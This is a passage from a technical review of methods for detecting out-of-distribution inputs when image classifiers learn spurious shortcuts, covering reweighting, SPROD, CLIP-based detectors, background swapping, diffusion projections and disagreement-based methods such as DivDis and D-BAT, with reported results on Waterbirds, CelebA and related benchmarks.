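Puli and colleagues used both steps, with the image border as the nuisance. For Waterbirds, 90% of the training pictures had the usual background and 90% of the test pictures had the unusual one. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 66% of the test pictures correctly, and one trained with their method classified 83% correctly. A network trained on data without the correlation reached 90%.

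They also combined two collections of chest X-rays. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one collection and 90% of the healthy cases from the other, and in testing they reversed this. They shrank the X-rays to 32 pixels across and used a four-pixel border, which shows no signs of pneumonia, as the nuisance. Accuracy rose from 37% to 61%, which is a large improvement but still poor, since guessing gives 50%. The border probably captures only some of the differences between the collections, since a scanner can affect the whole image.

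Another version of the method generates new pictures in which the label and the nuisance are unrelated, instead of reweighting the existing ones. It averaged 41% on the X-rays, and for Waterbirds its classifiers did no better than guessing on real pictures.

### Results for detection

Zhang and Ranganath tested detection on the same three tasks they had used to repeat the basic experiments, with correlation strengths of 0.7 and 0.9. The training sets were the same size at both strengths. The validation images had the same correlation as the training images, as they would if an engineer set aside part of an ordinary dataset.

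Reweighting generally improved all four output-based scores, but not the energy score on coloured digits. Zhang and Ranganath report exact figures for the energy score on Waterbirds at a correlation strength of 0.7, where AUROC rose from 82.1% to 86.9%. Each figure is an average over four runs with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference is only about twice its standard error. This alone would be weak evidence, but the improvement also appeared with other scores, on other datasets, and on three more versions of Waterbirds generated with different random seeds.

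Zhang and Ranganath suggest that detection improves because the classifier relies less on the shortcut. Accuracy on test sets with no correlation mostly fits this. At a correlation strength of 0.9, reweighting raised accuracy from 48.9% to 75.9% on the coloured digits and from 84.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. For Waterbirds at 0.7, however, detection improved even though accuracy went from 93.1% to 92.9%. One possible reason is that a background can increase the classifier's confidence without changing the label it predicts.

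With the Mahalanobis score, combining reweighting and the penalty improved detection on Waterbirds at both correlation strengths and on CelebA at 0.7. Results on CelebA at 0.9 varied too much between runs to show a clear benefit, and detection on the coloured digits did not improve.

The penalty probably failed on the digits because the researchers put both zeros and ones in each class. Once the colour is removed, the features of a class can form two clusters with the class mean between them, which is the weakness of the Mahalanobis score described earlier. Colour can partly hide this problem, so removing it can make detection worse. Zhang and Ranganath expect the penalty to work better when the core features predict the label perfectly.

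On Waterbirds, the image border worked about as well as the recorded background for both the MSP and the Mahalanobis score. Discarding pictures until all groups are the same size is a simpler way to break the correlation. It gave similar results for output-based detection but lower accuracy. At a correlation strength of 0.9, it would keep only 200 of the 1,000 pictures in the example above.

The table gives more results for Waterbirds at a correlation strength of 0.9. The last two rows use house numbers, which share no background with the training data.

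| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Reweighting and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 89.4% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| AUROC for predicting the background from the features | 93.5% | 92.7% | 74.5% |
| AUROC of the MSP on house numbers | 91.5% | 96.3% | 69.8% |
| AUROC of the Mahalanobis score on house numbers | 99.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

The penalty removed only part of the background information. Removing all of it would give an AUROC of 50% in the second row. On the coloured digits, the colour could still be predicted with an AUROC of 95.9%. Zhang and Ranganath used $\lambda = 1$ throughout and suspect that removing more of this information would improve detection.

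The penalty also made the MSP much worse at detecting house numbers, which the paper attributes to difficulties in training. Because training that helps one type of detector can harm the other, an engineer has to choose the type before training the classifier, and combining the two would be awkward.

### Why other training methods gave little

The five training methods that Ming and colleagues tried also used information about the nuisance, but they gave little or no improvement. The table shows the AUROC of the energy score on inputs that share a nuisance with the training data:

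| Training method | AUROC, Waterbirds | AUROC, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | 81.3% | 82.7% |
| Risk extrapolation (REx) | 81.3% | 81.9% |
| Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Domain-adversarial network (DANN) | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| Conditional domain-adversarial network (CDANN) | 82.1% | 82.9% |

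Results varied between runs, with standard deviations of 2.6 to 9.9 points, so Ming and colleagues concluded that none of the methods did significantly better than ordinary training. Zhang and Ranganath attribute much of this to treating each background as an environment.

IRM is designed to find features for which the same classifier is best in every environment, and REx penalises differences in average loss between environments. Neither method discourages the background shortcut if one environment contains all the water pictures and the other all the land pictures, with equal classes and a correlation strength of 0.9. The rule "water means waterbird, land means landbird" is then wrong on 10% of the pictures in each environment, so its average loss is the same in both and the REx penalty is zero. It is also the best possible rule based on the background in each environment, so it satisfies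 IRM as well.

The result would be different if the environments were two collections of photographs with correlation strengths of 0.9 and 0.7, because the rule would be wrong on 10% of one and 30% of the other. Even so, IRM can fail if there are too few environments or they are too similar. Reweighting needs only one collection, as long as it contains some exceptions to the rule.

DANN trains the classifier's features so that another network can't predict which environment a picture came from. When the environments are backgrounds, this makes the features independent of the background under the original training distribution. As explained above, that pushes the classifier to discard information about the bird.

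CDANN applies the same idea separately within each class, so it avoids that problem. However, Zhang and Ranganath show that it is more restrictive than reweighting alone and gives a less accurate classifier for some families of distributions. A background can help a classifier interpret the bird, for example by showing how the light has changed the colour of its feathers, but CDANN rules out features that depend on the background in this way.

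They derive, though, that CDANN's condition implies the independence their penalty is meant to enforce. The objection to CDANN therefore applies to the penalty too, which may be another reason the penalty hurt the MSP. Ming and colleagues tested CDANN only with the energy score, so their result doesn't show how CDANN would affect the Mahalanobis score.

Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. If each group is a combination of bird and background, landbirds over water are a group of their own, so the method protects them directly. Ming and colleagues define the groups that way in their paper, but Zhang and Ranganath point out that the shared code requires every group to contain all the classes. The groups would then be backgrounds, and the shortcut of predicting the bird from the background would be equally accurate in each of them.

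Group DRO depends heavily on how the groups are chosen. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) found that it can fail when the groups don't match the differences that matter at test time, because every example in a group gets the same weight. A variant that also weighted individual examples did better on tasks involving faces, sentence pairs and toxic comments.

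Even with suitable groups, group DRO may not be ideal for detection, which works better when all familiar birds score high. Suppose landbirds over water have an average loss of 0.6 that training can't reduce further, and the other groups have a loss of 0.3. Lowering the loss on those other groups doesn't improve the objective, so the classifier can remain less confident on them than it could be.

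The comparison between reweighting, at 86.9%, and group DRO, at 82.9%, is weaker than the averages make it look. The difference is only about 1.4 times the combined standard error, and group DRO's standard error alone is 2.3 points. Zhang and Ranganath also took the figures for the five methods from the earlier paper instead of rerunning them. A fair test would run both reweighting and group DRO on the same images, with groups defined by bird and background.

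### The cost of naming the nuisance

Nuisance-aware detection requires someone to know about the shortcut in advance, so it loses one of a detector's main attractions. If engineers had known about the chest drains, for example, they could have used reweighting to improve the pneumothorax classifier itself. The detector would still be useful for images of unseen classes.

Recording the nuisance can be difficult even when people know what it is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares methods for correcting shortcuts, using small datasets with very strong correlations. Delzer and Bender found that labelling the groups by hand is often infeasible and that an automated tool worked poorly on complex features and severe imbalance. Choosing between models was also unreliable because the validation data had so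 few exceptions to the correlation. Zhang and Ranganath's method has the same weakness. Their CelebA validation set has 728 images, so at a correlation strength of 0.9 about 73 are exceptions, and these carry half the weight in choosing which version of the network to keep.

Some newer reweighting methods need fewer group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) needs them only for the validation images. On the worst groups in several standard datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, it matched or beat several methods that use group labels for all the training images. It also gave relatively high weights to some images of birds on their usual background when the scene was hard to classify as land or water. These results are for classification, and it is an open question whether the method also improves detection.

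*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) raises two further problems with relying on small groups. A few examples don't cover the variety within a group, however much weight they get. Additional nuisances also make the groups smaller. With two unrelated nuisances, each at a correlation strength of 0.95, only about 12 of 4,795 training pictures would be exceptions to both.

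Correcting one shortcut can make some errors more common. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) studies a linear model in which every feature adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the correct label. Suppose the bird contributes 2, the background 1.5 and another object in the picture 2.5. If only the other object points to the wrong label, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, and the classifier is right. If training removes the background's influence, the total falls to −0.5, and the classifier is wrong. The worst case, where both nuisances point to the wrong label, improves from −2 to −0.5 but is still an error.

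Alavi removes the influence of a nuisance by editing images, for example by replacing the background. Reweighting the data to break the correlation has the same aim. Even after someone has corrected for the background, a second nuisance that nobody identified could still give an image of an unseen class high confidence, and a detector could miss it.

The critic adds computation during training. Zhang and Ranganath train it for two passes through the data after every update of the main network, and their training runs took from several minutes to several days. After training, scoring a new picture takes no longer than with an ordinary classifier.

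A later comparison by Zohrabi and colleagues raises the question of whether this training is worthwhile. They report an AUROC of 98.3% on Waterbirds for their own detector, which uses a pre-trained ResNet-18 and needs no nuisance labels. For reweighting with the Mahalanobis score, they give less than 90%, which they read from the plots in Zhang and Ranganath's paper. The exact gap is uncertain because they didn't rerun that method and versions of Waterbirds differ greatly. They also leave the pre-trained network unchanged, whereas Zhang and Ranganath train it further on Waterbirds, which tends to make detection worse. Part of the gap may therefore come from this further training rather than from how the two methods handle the shortcut.

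## Detection when the shortcut is unknown

Reweighting requires someone to name the nuisance before training. If no one can, a detector has to infer the shortcut from the training data or use features from a network that never learned it. SPROD, the detector that Zohrabi and colleagues compared with reweighting, combines the two approaches. It uses a pre-trained network without training it further on the task, and it looks for hidden groups among the training images that a simple classifier gets wrong.

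### Prototypes for hidden groups

SPROD starts from the feature vector $\phi(x)$ of every training image, scaled to length one. It then builds a set of prototypes, which are averages of these vectors, in three stages:

1. Average the vectors of each class to get one prototype per class.
2. Assign every training image to the class with the nearest prototype, which puts some images in the wrong class. For each class, average the correctly assigned images to get one prototype. Then average the images that went to each wrong class to get further prototypes.
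3. Within each class, move every image to the nearest of that class's new prototypes, and compute the averages again.

If $z$ is the scaled feature vector of a new image and $P$ is the full set of prototypes, the score is

$$S(x) = -\min_{p \in P} \lVert z - p \rVert$$

The method needs class labels but no nuisance labels, no examples of unfamiliar inputs and no tuning.

An invented example with two features, which ignores the scaling, shows why the extra prototypes help. The object feature is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the background feature is 2 for water and −2 for land. With a correlation strength of 0.9, the class averages are (1, 1.6) for waterbirds and (−1, −1.6) for landbirds. A landbird over water, at (−1, 2), is closer to the waterbird average than to its own class's, so stage 2 gives such birds their own prototype.

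| Picture | Features | Distance to nearest prototype, stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | (1, 2) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Landbird over water | (−1, 2) | 2.04 | 0 |
| Boat on water | (0, 2) | 1.08 | 1 |

With one prototype per class, a threshold that accepts 95% of the birds must allow distances up to 2.04, so it also accepts the boat. The extra prototypes barely change the boat's distance but bring the minority birds much closer to a prototype. The threshold can then be low enough to flag the boat, if birds within each group don't vary too much.

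Stage 3 deals with minority birds that stage 1 classified correctly. For example, stage 1 might correctly classify a landbird over water because its beak is very distinctive, and the bird would then shift the main landbird prototype towards water. Reassigning such birds to their nearest prototype removes most of this effect.

### What the mistakes have to reveal

SPROD assumes that misclassified images share a nuisance with the class they are mistaken for. This is plausible for landbirds over water, but less so if a nuisance belongs to only one class. For example, some ImageNet classifiers label a bird feeder as a hummingbird. A hummingbird without a feeder has no reason to resemble some other class, so the misclassified images may not form a useful group.

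Images can also end up in the wrong class because the label is wrong or the bird looks unusual. If the correlation strength is exactly 1.0, the training data contain no minority group to find. Having several nuisances at once is also difficult, because a two-class task allows at most two prototypes per class, no matter how many combinations of nuisances there are.

To check whether the mistakes are informative, Zohrabi and colleagues replaced stages 2 and 3 with K-means, a standard clustering method, using the same number of prototypes per class. SPROD generally did slightly better than this version on the three datasets with the strongest correlations, and about equally well on the others. On Waterbirds, even the single prototypes from stage 1 were competitive, but the full method's performance dropped less when the correlation strength rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The mistakes therefore seem to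 contain some information about the shortcut, though much of SPROD's performance comes from measuring distances in good features.

The extra prototypes also make SPROD more likely to accept a landbird shown against water. Accepting it is correct for an OOD detector, but doesn't help if a separate classifier then labels it a waterbird. SPROD can instead assign the label of the nearest prototype, which would be right in the example above.

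### Five datasets

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with eleven existing detectors on five datasets, using a pre-trained ResNet-50 that they left unchanged.

| Dataset | Classes | Nuisance | Spurious OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird, landbird | Background | Scenes without birds |
| CelebA | Blond, not blond | Gender | Bald men |
| UrbanCars | Urban car, country car | Background and a second object | Background and second object, no car |
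| Animals MetaCoCo | 24 kinds of animal | Eight settings, such as grass or snow | Two other kinds of animal |
| Spurious ImageNet | 100 ImageNet classes | Varies by class | The nuisance without the object |

UrbanCars shows cars pasted onto urban or country scenes, next to a typically urban or country object. In the training set, 3,606 country cars have both a country background and a country object, and only 10 have neither. Animals MetaCoCo, which the team assembled from an existing collection, uses real photographs of animals in their surroundings. Spurious ImageNet contains real photographs of things like bird feeders and graffiti that classifiers consistently mistake for a particular class.

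The table gives AUROC, then FPR95.

| Dataset | MSP | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3% / 87.9% | 90.2% / 49.2% | 98.6% / 4.8% | 98.8% / 4.7% |
| CelebA | 46.0% / 98.7% | 57.8% / 96.0% | 54.5% / 94.4% | 61.6% / 93.7% |
| UrbanCars | 38.5% / 97.3% | 91.8% / 39.0% | 91.1% / 42.5% | 97.4% / 19.0% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 79.7% / 83.8% | 62.9% / 93.0% | 79.7% / 79.9% | 82.1% / 70.1% |
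| Spurious ImageNet | 83.1% / 74.1% | 58.4% / 90.5% | 77.4% / 70.4% | 85.3% / 58.0% |
| Average | 61.9% / 88.4% | 72.2% / 73.5% | 80.3% / 58.4% | 85.0% / 49.1% |

SPROD had the best average on both measures, but the averages combine very different results. On Waterbirds, it was practically tied with nearest neighbours. UrbanCars alone accounts for about half of its lead over nearest neighbours in average FPR95. On Spurious ImageNet, where its central assumption fits poorly, three other detectors had a lower FPR95, the lowest being 52.6%.

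On CelebA, SPROD accepted 93.7% of the bald men, when guessing would accept 95%. Its FPR95 stayed between 91.8% and 94.8% with four sizes of ResNet and with DINOv2, a network pre-trained without labels. The paper notes that CelebA has many wrong labels, which may be one reason. Another may be that the features describe faces in general much better than hair.

Of the five datasets, Animals MetaCoCo is the closest to the boat-on-water example, because its spurious inputs show a real object of an unseen class in a familiar setting. SPROD's AUROC on this dataset was 82.1%, barely above the relative Mahalanobis score's 81.9%. Its lead in FPR95 was larger, at about 10 points over nearest neighbours. It is unclear how reliable that lead is, because the paper gives the standard deviation of SPROD's FPR95 as 12.0 points in the main table and 1.2 in the appendix.

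Conventional tests would not have revealed these differences. On house numbers and two collections of scenes, SPROD and nearest neighbours both had AUROCs of about 100% for all five training sets.

Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten networks, and SPROD had the highest average AUROC across the five datasets with every network. Its overall average was 86.1%, compared with 80.7% for nearest neighbours.

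### Frozen features and distances

Using an unchanged network probably explains much of the Waterbirds result, since further training on Waterbirds generally made detection worse. An engineer who needs that training for accurate classification could keep an unchanged copy of the network for the detector, though this would mean running two networks on every image. The detector would then avoid the classifier's shortcut, but it could not show whether a particular prediction relied on that shortcut.

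Detection also depends on how far an image is from the prototypes. Zohrabi and colleagues tested a version of SPROD that kept the same prototypes but applied softmax to the negative distances. This made detection much worse, particularly with two classes. Softmax uses only the differences between the distances, as it does with logits, so it discards how far away the image is overall.

The advantage of feature-based detectors shrinks when there are many classes. The Mahalanobis score beat the MSP by 28 points of AUROC on Waterbirds but lost to it by 25 points on Spurious ImageNet. The softmax version of SPROD also lost less on the two datasets with many classes. With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, whereas with 100 classes an unfamiliar image has to resemble one class more than the other 99 to get high confidence. But the datasets differ in other ways. For example,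 ResNet-50 is usually pre-trained on ImageNet, so its features may already suit the classes in Spurious ImageNet.

### Detectors that use class names

CLIP can classify images without training on the task, by comparing each image with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird". Zero-shot detectors turn these comparisons into a score. The simplest, MCM, applies softmax to the similarities and takes the maximum. Like the text-based detectors described earlier, NegLabel adds a list of other names, chosen to be far in meaning from the known classes. CMA adds neutral phrases instead.

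These methods do very well on Waterbirds in the figures that Zohrabi and colleagues collected from the original papers:

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 94.7% | 9.5% |
| MCM | 98.4% | 5.9% |
| CMA | 99.0% | 3.2% |
| SPROD with CLIP's image features | 99.0% | 2.9% |

The main text of the SPROD paper reports 98.6% for CMA and says SPROD beats it, but the paper's table shows the two tied and lists the 98.6% under another method. A gap this small between the best methods would mean little, because the test set-up affects scores far more. Other papers report AUROCs of 93.3% and 90.3% for the same method, MCM, on Waterbirds.

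The bigger problem is that a zero-shot detector never trains on the skewed Waterbirds images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out that such datasets are useful for testing whether a model learns a spurious correlation when it trains on skewed data. The detector's good result therefore doesn't show that it would resist a shortcut in its training data. The test images are also scenes without birds, and these scenes may match "a photo of a waterbird" less well than a boat with a swan-like hull would.

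CLIP has its own shortcuts, learned from the images and captions it was trained on. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives zebras in grasslands and sharks in water as examples. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured how backgrounds affect the confidence of two CLIP models and a similar model, SigLIP. None of the three was trained on Waterbirds. They used the gap between the two largest logits as each model's confidence, and set a threshold so that each model would answer about 80% of the bird pictures. With two classes, this gap ranks pictures exactly as the MSP does.

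The models answered far fewer pictures in some groups. In the group with the fewest answers, the share answered was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall share. Swapping the background behind a bird changed the gap between the logits, so the background was at least partly responsible.

Using the maximum logit instead reduced the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error rate among answered pictures by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, which has pictures of 60 kinds of object in six settings, the maximum logit helped two of the three models a little, but raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points for all three. Switching scores is therefore not a general remedy, even for a model that never trained on the skewed data.

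### Making outliers and swapping backgrounds

Outlier exposure needs a separate collection of unfamiliar images. *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2023) instead makes outliers from the training images. Its method, KIRBY, uses a class activation map to find the regions that contribute most to the classifier's prediction, erases them, and fills the holes with colours from their edges. A photo of a waterbird on a lake, for example, is meant to become a picture of the lake alone. A small extra network then learns to separate the original images from the altered ones using the classifier's features, while the classifier stays the same.

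With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, KIRBY's FPR95 averaged 26.7% over six unfamiliar datasets, compared with 58.7% for outlier exposure. With CIFAR-10, outlier exposure was slightly better, at 8.3% against 9.4%. KIRBY did much worse on photographs of places, the most similar of the six to the Waterbirds test. With CIFAR-100, its FPR95 on these photographs was 72.7%, compared with 68.0% for outlier exposure.

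The activation map could be a serious weakness when the shortcut is strong. If a classifier recognises waterbirds mainly by the water, the map may mark the water. KIRBY would then erase the lake, keep the bird and train the detector to reject birds. Kim and colleagues did not test this on Waterbirds. In their experiments, replacing the map with a randomly placed mask, before any filling in, lowered AUROC by less than one point on each of three datasets. Finding the object precisely therefore mattered little, but none of those datasets was built to contain a strong shortcut.

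Another option is to change the backgrounds while training the classifier. *BackMix* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) first tested the idea on photographs with hand-marked object outlines, using 12 known classes and 6 unknown ones. A network trained on ordinary photographs classified 80.1% of ordinary test images correctly, and its MSP had an AUROC of 67.2%. Training on objects against plain grey reduced accuracy to 17.9% and AUROC to 52.7%, because the network had never processed a real background. Training on objects pasted onto random backgrounds gave an accuracy of 76.4%, slightly lower than with ordinary photographs, but raised AUROC to 69.5%.

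AUROC rose much more, from 59.0% to 83.6%, when the known test objects also had random backgrounds. The unknown objects in that test were in untouched photographs, so a network trained on pasted images could have used traces of the pasting to tell them apart. The rise from 67.2% to 69.5% on ordinary images is probably a better measure of the backgrounds' effect.

BackMix uses an activation map, rather than hand-marked outlines, to estimate where the object is in a training image. It blanks out that area, pastes a square from the image onto another training image, and keeps the second image's label. This raised the AUROC of the plain MSP on a CIFAR-10 test from 67.7% to 91.3%. It also improved two stronger methods by 0.3 to 4.9 points across five tests.

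Like KIRBY, BackMix depends on the activation map. Wang and colleagues argue that training corrects errors in the map, because the method pastes wrongly marked backgrounds onto images of every class. In Zohrabi and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, however, BackMix with the energy score reached an AUROC of only 80.6% and an FPR95 of 81.7%. These results are far worse than SPROD's, although the networks differed.

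Newer work on backgrounds concentrates on classification. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, use synthetic images to separate the object and background parts of a vision-language model's features. They report over 90% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds with no minority examples in training, which leaves reweighting and SPROD without the examples they need. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes tests on dog breeds whose usual backgrounds change between training and use. It suggests that heavy use of standard image alterations may have made classifiers rely more on backgrounds. Neither approach requires background labels for each training image, but someone still has to suspect the background, and neither would help with a shortcut outside the background, such as a chest drain in an X-ray.

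### Subtracting the background

In *Projection Regret*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) detect unfamiliar images without a classifier. They train a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, on the familiar images without their labels. The detector adds a moderate amount of noise to a new image, and the model removes it. The resulting image, called a projection and written $\Pi(x)$, tends to keep the background but replace an unfamiliar object with a familiar one. For example, a boat on water might become a duck on similar water.

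The distance $d$ between the image and its projection includes some change in the background as well as the change of object. To cancel the background's share, the detector projects the projection again and subtracts. With the sign reversed so that familiar images score higher, and leaving out the averaging over different noise levels, the score is

$$S(x) = -\big[\, d(x, \Pi(x)) - d(\Pi(x), \Pi(\Pi(x))) \,\big]$$

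Suppose the first distance for the boat is 0.5, with 0.3 due to the object and 0.2 to the background. The second projection starts from a duck and changes only the background, so its distance is about 0.2 and the boat scores about 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A real duck has a distance of about 0.2 in both projections and scores about 0.

On Ming and colleagues' coloured digits, the method had an AUROC of 99.0% and an FPR95 of 4.2%. The paper compares this with an output-based score, which had an FPR95 of 30.4%. But GRAM, the feature-correlation detector, had already reached 4.3% on this task in Ming and colleagues' experiments, so the result is less of an advance than the paper's comparison suggests.

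Natural images were harder. The method distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which have similar backgrounds, with an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 62.0% for an earlier diffusion-based detector. All of the images were only 32 pixels wide, and Choi and colleagues warn that accuracy might fall on larger ones. They also warn that the method is much slower than other detectors that reconstruct the input. Still, a model trained without labels cannot learn a link between background and label, which removes one source of the problem.

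### Unusual combinations and unexpected colours

In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) split an image's features into several "slots", each covering roughly one object or part. A classifier labels every slot separately. The detector uses a different confidence score depending on whether the slots all agree, form a combination that occurred in training, or form a new one. For a picture of a dog and a shark in the sea, in which only the dog belonged to a known class, the method reduced the model's confidence from 52.9% to 20.8%.

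On ImageNet-1K, the method's AUROC was higher than that of OODD, a strong recent detector, by 2.1 points with one network and 0.7 points with another. The tests did not include spurious inputs like those in Waterbirds. It is also unclear how well unusual combinations separate new classes from known ones. The paper treats a dog in the ocean as an anomalous pairing, but a good classifier should still label it a dog.

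Even when no nuisance has been identified in advance, detectors detect some nuisances better than others. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors on artefacts such as ink marks in images of skin lesions. Most detected an artefact better when its colour was similar to that of the region the classifier relied on. For the Mahalanobis score, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. They confirmed that colour itself made a difference by recolouring the colour charts in other photographs.

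Feature-based detectors were the most affected. The team's explanation is that colour changes fall mainly along directions in which the training images already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis score gives such directions little weight. Removing these directions from the features reduced the problem for several detectors. But the researchers needed images of artefacts sorted by colour to find these directions, and an engineer wouldn't have such images for an artefact nobody had anticipated.

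## Flagging inputs on which equally good models disagree

The detectors described so far mostly compare a new input with the training data. Another approach is to train several models on the same data and flag the inputs on which they disagree. This doesn't require anyone to name the nuisance, and it can catch some errors that a perfect test of whether an input comes from the training distribution would miss.

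In the earlier example of cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal rule and the background rule differ only on pictures such as a cow in the desert. Researchers call such data underspecified, because the data don't determine which of several rules is right. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee and colleagues describe the candidates as all functions whose expected loss $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ on the training distribution $p$ is at most a small number $\varepsilon$:

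$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

These models all do well on data from the training distribution, so more of it barely helps to choose between them, and they rarely disagree on it. If two models are each wrong on 1% of familiar inputs, they can disagree on at most 2% of them, because they agree whenever both are right. Frequent disagreement is therefore a sign that the inputs differ from most of the training data.

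The approach is attractive because it can flag pictures like a landbird over water, which a membership detector may have to accept. A model that relies on the bird and a model that relies on the background will label such a picture differently. This can happen even in Waterbirds, where the training set includes some of these exceptions, because a network can memorise them and still rely on the background for new images.

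The hard part is getting two models that rely on different features. Ordinary training favours the same easy features every time, so repeating it tends to produce models that rely on the same shortcut.

### Training heads to make independent predictions

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several final layers, called heads, that share the same features. It needs labelled training images and a set of unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used, called the target data. The loss has three parts:

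$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat{y}_i; \hat{y}_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y)\big)$$

The first part is the cross-entropy of each head on the labelled images. The second is the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads on the target data, which is zero if the predictions are independent. The third stops a head from giving nearly every target image the same label, by comparing the share of each label in its predictions with an expected share.

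Training the heads to give opposite answers can produce a head that relies on exactly the same feature as another and simply reverses its answers on the target data. Suppose the target data consist of 100 pictures, with 25 of each combination of bird and background, and the first head uses only the background. The table compares three possible second heads.

| Second head | Pictures on which the heads agree | Mutual information |
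|---|---|---|
| Uses the background in the same way | 100 | 0.69 |
| Reverses the background rule | 0 | 0.69 |
| Uses the bird | 50 | 0 |

The first head's answer determines the answer of a head that copies or reverses it, so the mutual information is at its maximum, log 2, in both cases. The first head's answer gives no information about the answer of a head that uses the bird, so minimising mutual information favours using the bird.

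In its second stage, DivDis chooses a head. It ranks the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ, has a person label the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. On images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, one label was enough. Saliency maps can sometimes replace labels. On the joined images, the maps showed one head focusing on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose the right head from a single training image.

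### How well DivDis classifies

Lee and colleagues tested how well the chosen head classifies images. They did not test whether disagreement between heads detects unfamiliar inputs, so their results show only that the method can find a second useful rule.

On standard Waterbirds, DivDis reached 81.0% accuracy on the worst group when the researchers tuned its settings without nuisance labels. The next best method was Just Train Twice, which retrains a model with extra weight on the images that a first model got wrong. It reached 62.5%. With nuisance labels for tuning, Just Train Twice was slightly ahead, at 86.7% against 85.6%. On CelebA, DivDis reached 55.0% either way, while Just Train Twice reached 40.6% without nuisance labels and 81.1% with them. DivDis therefore helps on these datasets mainly because it depends less on nuisance labels. The comparison somewhat favours DivDis, because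 only DivDis used unlabelled target images.

The advantage was larger when Lee and colleagues removed both minority groups from the Waterbirds training set, so that the background predicted the label perfectly:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% |
| Ordinary ensemble of two models | 34.8% |
| Better of two ordinary models, chosen with target labels | 36.0% |
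| DivDis | 82.4% |

In this setting, the training data contain no exceptions to the correlation, so reweighting methods have nothing to reweight. Choosing the better of two ordinary models hardly helped either, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background. DivDis also needed fewer labels, doing better with four labelled target images than two alternatives did with 128. One alternative added minority images to the training set, and the other retrained the last layer on a set with equal numbers from each group.

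This result depends heavily on the target data. They came from the Waterbirds validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often over land and water, so they contained many examples of the missing combinations.

Lee and colleagues also applied DivDis to the chest drains. For collapsed lungs without a drain, AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.737, while for those with a drain it changed from 0.904 to 0.902. The improvement was small and relied on knowing the shortcut. The researchers had selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which a hospital that didn't suspect the drains could not have done.

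### Penalising agreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, tested a similar idea for both classification and detection. Their method, D-BAT, trains separate models one after another. The first gets ordinary training and will probably learn the shortcut. The second has to fit the training data too, but also pays a penalty for agreeing with the first model on unlabelled images from outside the training distribution. With two classes, if the models give one of the classes probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the penalty is

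$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big)$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two labels would differ if each were sampled from its model's predicted probabilities. If both models give a class 95%, that probability is 0.095 and the penalty is 2.35. If the second model gives it 5% instead, the probability is 0.905 and the penalty is 0.10.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, this penalty makes the second model use a different feature. Colour, shape and label are each 0 or 1, and in the training data all three are always equal. The first model predicts the label from colour. The unlabelled data contain only the two combinations missing from training, in equal numbers:

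| Colour | Shape | First model's answer | Second model's answer | Reason for the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Training label |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Training label |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Penalty for agreeing |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Penalty for agreeing |

The second model's answer equals the shape in every row. The proof depends on the unlabelled data containing shapes and colours in these new combinations, and on the inputs having no other features that the second model could use to disagree.

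The experiments on coloured digits were close to this case. Each of the ten digits had its own colour in training, but colours were random in testing. A model trained the ordinary way classified 12.3% of test images correctly, close to guessing, while D-BAT's better model classified 90.2% correctly. In another version, the classes were the digits 0 to 4 and the unlabelled images showed the digits 5 to 9 in random colours. Accuracy still rose from 27.1% to 90.1%, so the unlabelled images did not need to show the task's classes.

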